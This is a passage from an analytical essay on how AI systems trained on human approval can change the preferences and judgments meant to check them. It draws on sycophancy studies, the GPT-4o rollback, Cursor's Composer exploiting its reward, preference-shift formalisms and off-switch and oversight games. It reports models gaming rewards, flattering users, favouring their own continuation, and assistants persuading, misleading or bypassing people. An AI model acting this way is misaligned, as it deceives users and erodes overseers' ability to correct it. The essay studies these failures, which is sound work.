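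Each rater knew what was good about the answer and what was irrelevant, but the form only let them choose between two answers, which conveys at most one bit. They could have given the developer this distinction by also marking the irrelevant sentences.

The same method amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own continued existence. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share with the bias from 11.0% to 33.2%. Independent reward models that gave lower scores to answers containing the word than to otherwise similar answers did not prevent the increase, because the better answers in this model's output were the biased ones.

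Hahm and colleagues tried several existing remedies. Two specialised reward models limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the bias reached 100% of answers, and the trained model beat the original in more than 90% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but quality also improved more slowly.

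Alignment tampering requires a link between quality and bias but, despite its name, does not require a model to know that it is in training. The researchers created that link themselves and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. It might well arise when most of the good examples come from one biased writer or model.

### Do people rate flattery more highly?

Training on human approval would select for flattery only if people reward it, and the evidence suggests that they do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic one's, in both hypothetical situations and live conversations. To a developer who hasn't measured this effect, the higher ratings look like better quality.

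Records of real use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could distort what users believe, how they judge questions of value, or what they do. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

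When there were signs that a distortion had actually occurred, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were far lower from users who seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then feeling that it "wasn't me". This may mean that people stop approving once they notice the harm, and that their own false beliefs are harder to notice. The second comparison is partly circular, though, because the classifiers often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. We also can't tell from the records how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer.

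It is less certain whether such preferences make trained models more sycophantic. Earlier researchers found that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of this evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

The clearest case from a widely used product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI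 overruled them because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

The problem didn't show up in the approval ratings, but the testers still noticed it, perhaps because they were asking how the model behaved in general and not whether they liked a particular answer. The film raters who could detect a manipulative recommender had done something similar.

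### Training in batches

These dangers may be smaller than they look, because most developers do not train a chatbot while it is talking to the people who judge it. They collect the judgments first and then train the chatbot against a fixed reward model. Nobody reads the chatbot's answers during that last step, so it can't gain by changing anyone's mind or by avoiding questions, as the agent in the grid did.

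However, each round of training can still select for errors that raters miss, because a fixed reward model preserves the raters' weaknesses. Wen and colleagues and Hahm and colleagues both found their effects with fixed reward models. Developers also collect new ratings for the next model, and the people who give them may have spent months using the last one.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its Composer model on the responses of real users and can release a new version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They describe two ways the model exploited its reward. At first, the engineers discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty, so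 the engineers began counting those requests as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers discovered this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for programming, where bad code tends to cause trouble later. They can also measure whether the model's edits remain in a customer's code, which depends less on first impressions than a rating does. But if a chatbot talks someone into a preference, that person may never encounter anything equivalent to a failing program.

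### Paid raters

Paid annotators have traditionally supplied most of the comparisons for RLHF. They have less reason than users to reward flattery, because the chatbot is usually not flattering them and has no information about them as individuals. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the targeting they observed, unless the annotators write the conversations themselves. Without that targeting, a model can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators.

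Some evidence suggests that who gives the ratings makes a difference. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which are reward models trained on preferences, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite distorting answers. When they chose the answers it scored highest, from as many as 32, the share of distorting answers changed little. The share should have risen if the model's scores had matched the apparent preferences of users who gave thumbs-up ratings. But the model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result may be due as much to those criteria as to who gave the ratings. The preference model also did little to discourage distorting answers.

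Paid raters lack a viewer's private knowledge of what she enjoyed, which matters particularly when the system is learning preferences. But the viewer is also the person the system has the most opportunity to sway and gets the most reward for swaying. If a developer replaces her rating with a stranger's, the judgment is harder to corrupt but contains less of the information the developer needed.

### Tests for flattery

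Developers can also test for sycophancy directly. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025. It later said it would add one and would be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good. This should make that failure less likely to recur, because the flattery was obvious once somebody looked for it.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots misbehaved only in certain situations or with certain people, which general tests rarely included. This suggests how a model could pass such tests and still misbehave. The researchers recommend checking conversations like those in the training data, which usually only the developer can do. Even then, their automated judges recognised blatant encouragement of harm but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice tasks.

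Flattery about preferences is harder to test for than flattery about facts. On a factual question, a developer can have two simulated users state opposite opinions and check whether the chatbot agrees with both. But if the chatbot gives two people different advice about which film to watch or which job to take, the advice may be flattery or it may reflect real differences in their preferences. The developer would have to ask them which it was, and by then the advice may have changed what they want.

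## If the preference itself has changed, is there still an error to find?

Suppose a listener would have given ambient music 2 stars out of 5 before she joined a streaming service. The service predicts 4 and recommends the genre for months, and she now gives it 4. We can't tell from the rating alone whether this is a report shift or a preference shift. If it is a report shift, she enjoys the music no more than before, and the prediction is still two stars too high. If it is a preference shift, she has come to like the genre, and the prediction matches what she feels.

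Partial shifts are just as ambiguous. Let μ be the share of the distance to the prediction that her preference has moved, and λ, as before, the share that her report moves from her present preference. The gap between the prediction and her rating is then

(1 − λ)(1 − μ) × the original gap

so the ratings reveal only the product. If she gives 3 stars, she may still feel 2 and have reported halfway to the prediction, or she may honestly feel 3. She may also have shifted by about 29% in each way, and feel 2.6. More ratings under the same conditions can't separate these cases, even for a developer who knows what she originally preferred. The anchoring experiments with television viewers gave some indication only because the researchers chose whether people saw the number before or after the episode.

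Her final rating is fairly good evidence that she enjoys the genre now, unless she is just repeating the number on the screen, but it is poor evidence that the first prediction was right. If months of recommendations would have brought almost anyone to 4, a rating of 4 is as likely from someone who started at 2 as from someone who started at 4. The developer could reply that the prediction was always about how she would feel by now, in which case it was correct.

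### Four standards of error

Whether the system made an error therefore depends on what we compare its prediction with. Suppose that her preference really has changed, that friends would have brought her up to 2.5 stars without the service, and that on reflection she would settle on 3, because she thinks she often plays the music only to avoid silence.

| Standard | Her rating by that standard | Error in a prediction of 4 |
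|---|---|---|
| What she preferred before | 2 | 2 stars too high |
| What she prefers now | 4 | none |
| What she would prefer now without the system | 2.5 | 1.5 stars too high |
| What she would endorse on reflection | 3 | 1 star too high |

Each standard has a weakness. The first would hold an adult to what she liked as a child. The second gives the system full credit for a match it produced by changing her. The third allows for ordinary changes of taste, but it depends on a life she did not live, and it counts every improvement the system brought about as a mistake. The fourth may be the most attractive, but nobody can observe it. Philosophers have described the ideal judge as fully informed, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth thought such a judge would have to know everything (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*).

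The first two standards differ less when the shift is incomplete. If her preference has moved from 2 stars to 3 and the prediction is still 4, the prediction is too high by both standards, and her honest rating shows it. The difference matters when the developer corrects the prediction, because a prediction of 3 is right by her present preference but still one star too high by her earlier one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

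Carroll and colleagues put the problem in formal terms. A Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts over time, consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores each step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover anything in a person that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probabilities take the form

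T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which means that an action a can change the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ in the same step. Any step can then receive a score from any version of the person, including versions who were not there at the time. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the reward functions of all the versions that the person could become.

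In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state.

| Who evaluates the action | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The recommendations below assume that Bob starts in his natural state.

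| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | show them, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | show them |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | leave him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | leave him alone |
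| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the system may not change how his preferences develop | leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, ignoring all later steps | leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | the version of Bob that the designer considers right | depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | leave him alone |

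Over three steps, the real-time objective gives the system −100 for the first conspiracy theory and 100 for each of the next two, a total of 100. Leaving Bob alone earns 30. Recommenders trained on clicks over a long period roughly follow this objective, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF for chatbots to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

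Most of the other objectives protect Bob but fail elsewhere. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the initial-reward objective would keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Under the initial-reward, natural-shifts and myopic objectives, the system would push him into it. Under the constrained objective and ParetoUD, it would leave him alone, but these two are so cautious that they often recommend doing nothing, which is a poor design for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

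Another example suggests that no better formula exists. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, yet a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. So a developer could know how every version of a person would rate every action and still not know which ratings reveal an error.

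Developers may be unable to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even if the true numbers differ or a fuller description would tell the two apart. Developers get their numbers by asking people or watching what they do, and a convinced conspiracy theorist may well report as much satisfaction as a woman who has just been for a run. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on what the model leaves out.

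### An insider on her new taste

One response is that the listener has lost nothing that matters, because she still knows better than the service what she likes now. If the service predicts that she will love a new ambient album and she finds it dull, her reaction is information the service lacks. The toy model supports this view if T stands for her present preference. A preference shift then can't hide an error, because an honest report still reveals the whole gap between the prediction and what she feels. If her preference moves all the way to the prediction, her rating adds no information, but by this standard no error remains.

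This works only if the new preference has some stability. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post about AI systems that satisfy human preferences by changing them, distinguishes an "engineered fanatic", who has acquired particular values from the system, from a "yes-man", who agrees to whatever the system suggests. If the service has made the listener devoted to ambient music, she will complain when it plays opera, and her complaint is informative. But if she would have liked opera just as much if the service had recommended it, her approval can't help anyone choose between the two.

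A service that made its users agree with whatever it chose would never make a mistake if judged by their present preferences, which is a good reason not to use this standard alone. The standard is still sensible for many everyday errors, such as recommending a bad album by an artist a user has come to love.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A second response is that the 4-star rating doesn't test the prediction of 4 stars, because the prediction helped to bring it about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their first example is a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention recommendations that shape preferences.

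Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that if outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model, and the function used to measure error meets certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles at a point they call performatively stable. At that point, the model is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining it again would change nothing.

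In a simplified version of their coin example, a coin comes up heads 60% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points. A forecast of 60% therefore produces heads 63% of the time. Retraining on that result raises the forecast to 63%, which produces heads 63.9% of the time. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome both settle at about 64.3%. Nothing in the data then shows that the coin would have come up heads less often without the forecast.

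The forecast with the smallest squared error can differ from the stable one. With these numbers, it is 75%, although the coin then comes up heads only 67.5% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds. For the same reason, a recommender optimized only for accurate predictions may gain more from making people's tastes easier to predict than from learning the tastes they already have.

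Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proved that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. We can therefore learn little from accuracy alone about a system that can influence outcomes. Inaccuracy can also be a good sign. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a disease early enough to prevent it, where preventing the disease makes the prediction false.

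"Escaped testing" is still a little too strong. The listener's rating confirmed that she would give ambient music 4 stars after months of recommendations, but it didn't test whether the genre suited her better than others did. If the service had predicted 1 star and hidden the genre, she might never have learned to like it, and that prediction would have looked fairly accurate too.

### Preferences that people build when asked

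Both of these responses assume that the listener started with a definite preference, which many psychologists doubt. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering the question, so their answer depends on how they are asked.

The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, who ran one of their experiments in a Las Vegas casino. They offered people two bets, played with 25-cent chips.

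| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips |

The two bets, a safer one and a long shot, are each worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding with better incentives and other controls, but found the same reversals.

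If preferences work like this, the listener may never have had a 2-star opinion of ambient music. She would have said "2" to one question on one evening, and something else to another. There is then no sharp line between a report shift and a preference shift, because answering the question is part of forming the preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention, and that designers should consider how an AI system affects the way preferences develop over time.

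But the casino experiment does not show that there was no signal to lose. The two bets had the same average value, so many people were probably close to indifferent. The reversals also followed a pattern, with people paying more attention to the amounts of money when they had to answer with an amount. When the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. They disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People were apparently weighing the same features differently rather than inventing answers from nothing. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, argues that whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means. If it means only that they vary with context, all preferences are constructed, but they can still contain plenty of information.

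Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest where that information comes from. In their account, people evaluate the options in several ways, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. The listener may find ambient music soothing, repetitive and good to work to. If the service starts to describe it as "focus music", she may give more weight to how well it suits work and raise her rating to 4, while finding the music as repetitive as ever. Her overall rating was never fixed, but she still has private information about how the music sounds to her.

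Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences change too much with time and context to serve as the target for a general assistant. They would instead judge the assistant by standards that the people it affects should agree on for what makes a good assistant. It can then be in error whatever rating a user gives it. A service that wore a user down with repetition could have failed her even if she is now content. But somebody still has to judge what a good assistant would do, and AI systems can influence that judgment too.

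### Sour grapes

A recommender can change people's preferences without persuading them, by limiting what they encounter. The philosopher Jon Elster described this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

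Suppose that the service stops showing the listener jazz, and after a year she says that she doesn't miss it. She will be sincere, and her ratings will show no problem. But if she lost interest because jazz was unavailable, she may go back to it as soon as it reappears. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who, for much the same reason, refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when people formed them under inequality.

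Elster's critics think this suspicion can go too far. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them on reflection. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it has hardly made a mistake. Bruckner's test is the fourth standard in the table above, and it works for the runner because she knows about the injury. The listener may not know that the service has been hiding jazz, and she would have to find that out before anyone relies on her endorsement.

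### Influence through evidence and argument

Influence often improves people's judgments. A friend might explain to a listener that ambient music changes slowly on purpose, and she might then hear things in it that she had missed. A developer who threw out her later rating because someone had influenced it would lose the better-informed of her two opinions. A person who never changed her mind in response to evidence would also be bad at checking any system.

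People's agreement can't be used to test a system if its influence would have worked just as well had the claim behind it been false. Suppose a system's claims are equally likely to be true or false. If people accept 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a claim they accept has an 80% chance of being true. If the system's manner persuades them to accept 80% of both, the chance is still 50%, and the developer learns nothing from their agreement. The people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot were only about 1.16 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

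A sound argument passes this test if people check its premises, since they would have rejected it if a premise had been false. Flattery and repetition fail it, and true statements can too. If a system could find five true and favourable facts about any album, reading five such facts about one particular album should not change anybody's opinion of it. In the British experiments on political persuasion, prompting GPT-4o to present facts lowered the accuracy of its claims, so people persuaded by an argument full of evidence were not necessarily persuaded because it was true.

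Carroll and colleagues apply a similar idea to people's beliefs. They find it odd to say that someone's reward function has changed when she wants something different only because she has learned a fact. A designer could score outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct, so that deceiving them would not raise the system's score. This would settle many of the political cases, where people changed their minds about what a policy would do. But the designer would have to know which beliefs are correct, and the approach helps little with ambient music, where the listener may have no false beliefs.

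For tastes, we can ask whether the same methods would have instilled a different taste equally well. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a test of this kind, in which a process is honest if the person's final values do not depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. If the service could have made her just as devoted to country or techno by promoting them, her devotion is better evidence about the service than about the music. The post also identifies a flaw in the test. AI systems with many different goals would all benefit from turning her into a yes-man, so the outcome would hardly vary with the goal and the process would wrongly pass.

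Influence that fails these tests isn't necessarily bad for the person. The trainer's nudge gets Diana moving without convincing her of anything, and she may be right to welcome it. But if nudging always makes her approve of having exercised, her approval can't show that exercising was the right choice that day.

### Companies whose value depends on their share price

Share prices can also change what they measure, which makes the comparison with markets more useful here. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on how this happens. Managers learn from prices, as when a company announces a takeover, sees its shares fall and cancels the deal, and their pay often depends on the share price. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets: The Impact of Prices on Takeovers* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) used withdrawals from mutual funds to isolate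 changes in price. It found that a fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile made a company seven percentage points more likely to become a takeover target, compared with an average likelihood of 6%. Financial models can also change the prices they describe. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo showed that a famous formula for pricing options "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

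Insiders' profits are a less reliable test of prices under these conditions. Suppose a director knows her company is weak and sells her shares, but the high share price then attracts enough capital and good staff to make the company strong. She loses money even though she was right about the company when she sold. Her loss looks like evidence that the price was right all along, much as the listener's 4 stars seem to confirm the prediction.

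Bond and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of efficiency. A price has forecasting efficiency if it accurately predicts the company's value, and revelatory efficiency if it reveals what decision-makers need to know to increase that value. They illustrate the difference with a model by James Dow and Gary Gorton. In one of its two equilibria, traders expect a company not to invest, so they don't find out whether its project is good. Since the price then reveals nothing about the project, the company doesn't invest. The price accurately predicts the company's value but doesn't help the company decide whether to invest. A recommender can end up in the same position if it predicts that a user won't play jazz and so never offers it.

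Another model in the review concerns a board that would replace a bad manager. A middling share price may mean that the company is mediocre, or that it is in serious trouble and traders expect the board to step in. The board can't tell which from the price alone, so it needs information of its own. A developer who relies on predictions that already account for the system's influence also needs information beyond those predictions.

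The comparison breaks down when we ask what counts as a loss. Bond and colleagues describe a speculator who knows nothing about a company but bets against its shares. The price falls, the manager takes this as bad news and cancels a profitable project, and the company becomes less valuable. The speculator's bet pays off, but an economist can still say that it did damage, because the project would have earned money and a dollar is worth the same to the shareholders before and after. The listener has no fixed unit like this. If she now gives ambient music 4 stars and has forgotten why she once gave it 2, she would have to judge what she lost using preferences that the system has changed.

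## Does a system still have reason to defer to people it has influenced?

People's judgments help developers find a system's errors, and they can also help the system itself. A system that is unsure what a person wants can defer to her by letting her approve or stop an action before it acts. Some alignment researchers hope to build systems that accept correction because her answer helps them do what she wants. That reason seems weaker if the system has already influenced her answer.

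### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person, U, may be positive or negative. It tries to maximise her utility but doesn't know U. She knows U but can't describe her preferences fully enough for the robot to work it out. The robot moves first and has three options.

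| Robot's move | Result if she would stop the action | Result if she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing her | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the full benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the other two moves, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain over the better of the other two moves is

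Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

The left-hand quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand one is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. The result holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Waiting then helps only a little, but it does no harm, because she will allow the action if the robot is right.

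The theorem is a version of a standard result in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive, so the gain from waiting is the value of her private signal. That gain disappears if her decision doesn't depend on U. If she allows every action with the same probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which can't be better than both acting and switching off. If a system has persuaded her to approve everything, p = 1 and the robot gets the same result whether or not it asks her.

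### An assistant that books a trip

A system still has some reason to ask people it has influenced, as long as it hasn't completely persuaded them. Suppose an AI assistant could book a non-refundable trip for someone, and the trip is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant asks and she judges for herself, she approves only good trips, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her private signal is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.

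Now suppose the assistant first describes the trip so persuasively that she would approve a bad one with probability m, while still approving every good one. Asking is then worth 6 − 4m, which is 4(1 − m) more than booking without asking. A trip she approves is good with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4m).

| Chance m that she approves a bad trip | Value of asking | Gain over not asking | Chance that an approved trip is good | Share of trips she approves |
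|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 81% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 62.5% | 96% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The assistant has less reason to ask as m rises, but it still has some reason unless she would approve every bad trip. In practice, asking also takes up her time. If we subtract 1 point for that, the assistant does better by booking without asking once m exceeds 0.75. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the assumptions that asking has no downside, that the person is rational, and that the game lasts one round. In a longer game, a robot that lets someone switch it off also gives up its chances to learn and act later.

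The probability m is different from the influence weight λ. Suppose she privately values a trip at −10 and the assistant's estimate is 2. A weight of 0.35 moves her valuation only to −5.8, so she still refuses. The weight would have to exceed 0.83 to change her answer. But if she values the trip at −1, the same weight moves her to +0.05, and she approves. Moderate influence therefore mostly removes people's objections to mildly bad actions, but the harm could still add up if a system proposes many of them.

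### Serving people and winning their approval

An assistant that shares the traveller's goals loses 0.4 points for every 0.1 that its persuasion adds to m. It should still tell her honestly what the trip is like, since that makes her answer more accurate. An assistant rewarded for approval gains by persuading her, because the share of its proposals she approves, 0.6 + 0.4m, rises with m. The same incentive can make chatbots more persuasive when developers train them on approval.

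We can't tell the two assistants apart by counting how often they defer, because both might ask permission before every booking. The one that seeks approval may be especially likely to ask. A falling refusal rate doesn't distinguish them either, because the assistant may have become more persuasive or may have learned to propose better trips.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found situations in which an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person does best by limiting what she sees. In one, she is choosing a version of a software package, and only the assistant knows which versions will work on her computer. If it has no other way to tell her, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. The assistant never needs to hide anything from a person who acts optimally if it has no private information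 or can communicate freely with her.

A system can also have a reason to withhold information when people make mistakes. In a second example, one of two settings for a command is better by either 1 point or 7. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary gives only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. In the model, people choose wrongly more often when the difference looks small. If her choices are moderately random, she averages 3.93 points after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The benefit of withholding information is very small in this example, and it depends on how people make mistakes.

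In the most troubling example, a person is choosing between two computers of the same type, and an assistant makes one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers. It can then choose correctly for her later. So an assistant can value information that only she has and still mislead her to get it.

### When people also reject good actions

Persuasion makes the traveller approve too much, but people also refuse things they would have enjoyed. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the original calculation to allow any pattern of mistakes. If she answers wrongly with probability ε, whether the trip is good or bad, asking is worth

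6(1 − ε) − 4ε = 6 − 10ε

Asking is better than booking without asking only if this exceeds 2, so ε must be below 0.4. Because the stakes are equal on both sides, she has to be wrong less often than the assistant would be if it booked every trip, which is 40% of the time because 40% of trips are bad.

Suppose a persuaded person approves a bad trip with probability m and refuses a good one with probability r. The gain from asking her is then 4(1 − m) − 6r. At m = 0.35, asking her is worthwhile as long as she refuses fewer than 43% of good trips, but at m = 0.9 the limit falls to 7%. Ordinary carelessness could then give even a well-meaning assistant a reason to bypass her, although she was well worth asking before it persuaded her.

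Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and her decision depends strongly on U. If influence makes her decision independent of U, π′(U) is zero and the gain can't be positive, however uncertain the robot is. So a developer can't restore the incentive just by making the robot more uncertain. Even when her decisions are informative, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes the robot less useful to her.

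These calculations also assume that the system knows how often people make mistakes. If the trip assistant believes m is 0 when it is really 0.35, it will take every approval as proof of a good trip, although almost one approved trip in five is bad. It will keep asking, but it will learn the wrong preferences from her answers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes the related point that an AI system might not defer because it may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by doing so, or because it might not value learning.

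### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and proves that if one side's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can make every decision without loss. So if the person knows nothing relevant that the system doesn't, the system has an optimal strategy that never defers to her. Never deferring does no harm if she has already told the system what she knows, but it may do harm if the system talked her out of what she knew before she could share it.

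Garber and colleagues found that a system can defer less to a person who is better informed. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person can see which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant can see which of two types of code it has. All six combinations of version and type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
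|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, they do best when the assistant always asks and she approves only on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. If she sees the whole number, they do best when the assistant runs type A code immediately and asks only about type B. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she refuses only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.33. If the assistant asked every time, she couldn't tell the two types apart, and the average would be only 1.17.

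The person's extra information makes the pair more successful, yet the assistant consults her half as often. How often a system defers is therefore a poor measure of how useful people's information is to it. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may omit some of what a person cares about, in which case maximising them without consulting her could still be a mistake.

The AI's request can also be a person's only way to learn that something is wrong. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a game in which only the person knows what she values and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. Its setup comes from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which the AI either acts or asks, while the person decides whether to trust it or oversee it. She can't stop the AI unless it asks.

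In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. If she cares about safety, the action is worth −840 to her when the shelf is faulty and +430 when it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects a benefit of 49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf gives way.

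Both would do better if they understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the request would then warn her and she would stop the robot. The robot isn't sure how much she cares about safety, but asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she cares enough to stop it were more than about 12%, and in the example it is 50%. If the robot asked about every shelf, its requests couldn't warn her.

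Influence can cause the same failure. Without a warning, the operator would stop the robot only if she thought the chance of a fault was above about 34%. Suppose she put it at 40% at first, and the robot's reassuring reports lowered her estimate to 30%. She would stop overseeing the robot, and it would then have no reason to ask. Her preferences would not have changed, since she would be just as unhappy about a collapsed shelf. She would at least learn from the accident that she had been wrong.

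### When the system can change the utility itself

Most importantly, these models omit the possibility that a system may be able to change U. In the off-switch game, U is fixed, and the robot can only learn its value. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a person's preferences to change between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot affect it.

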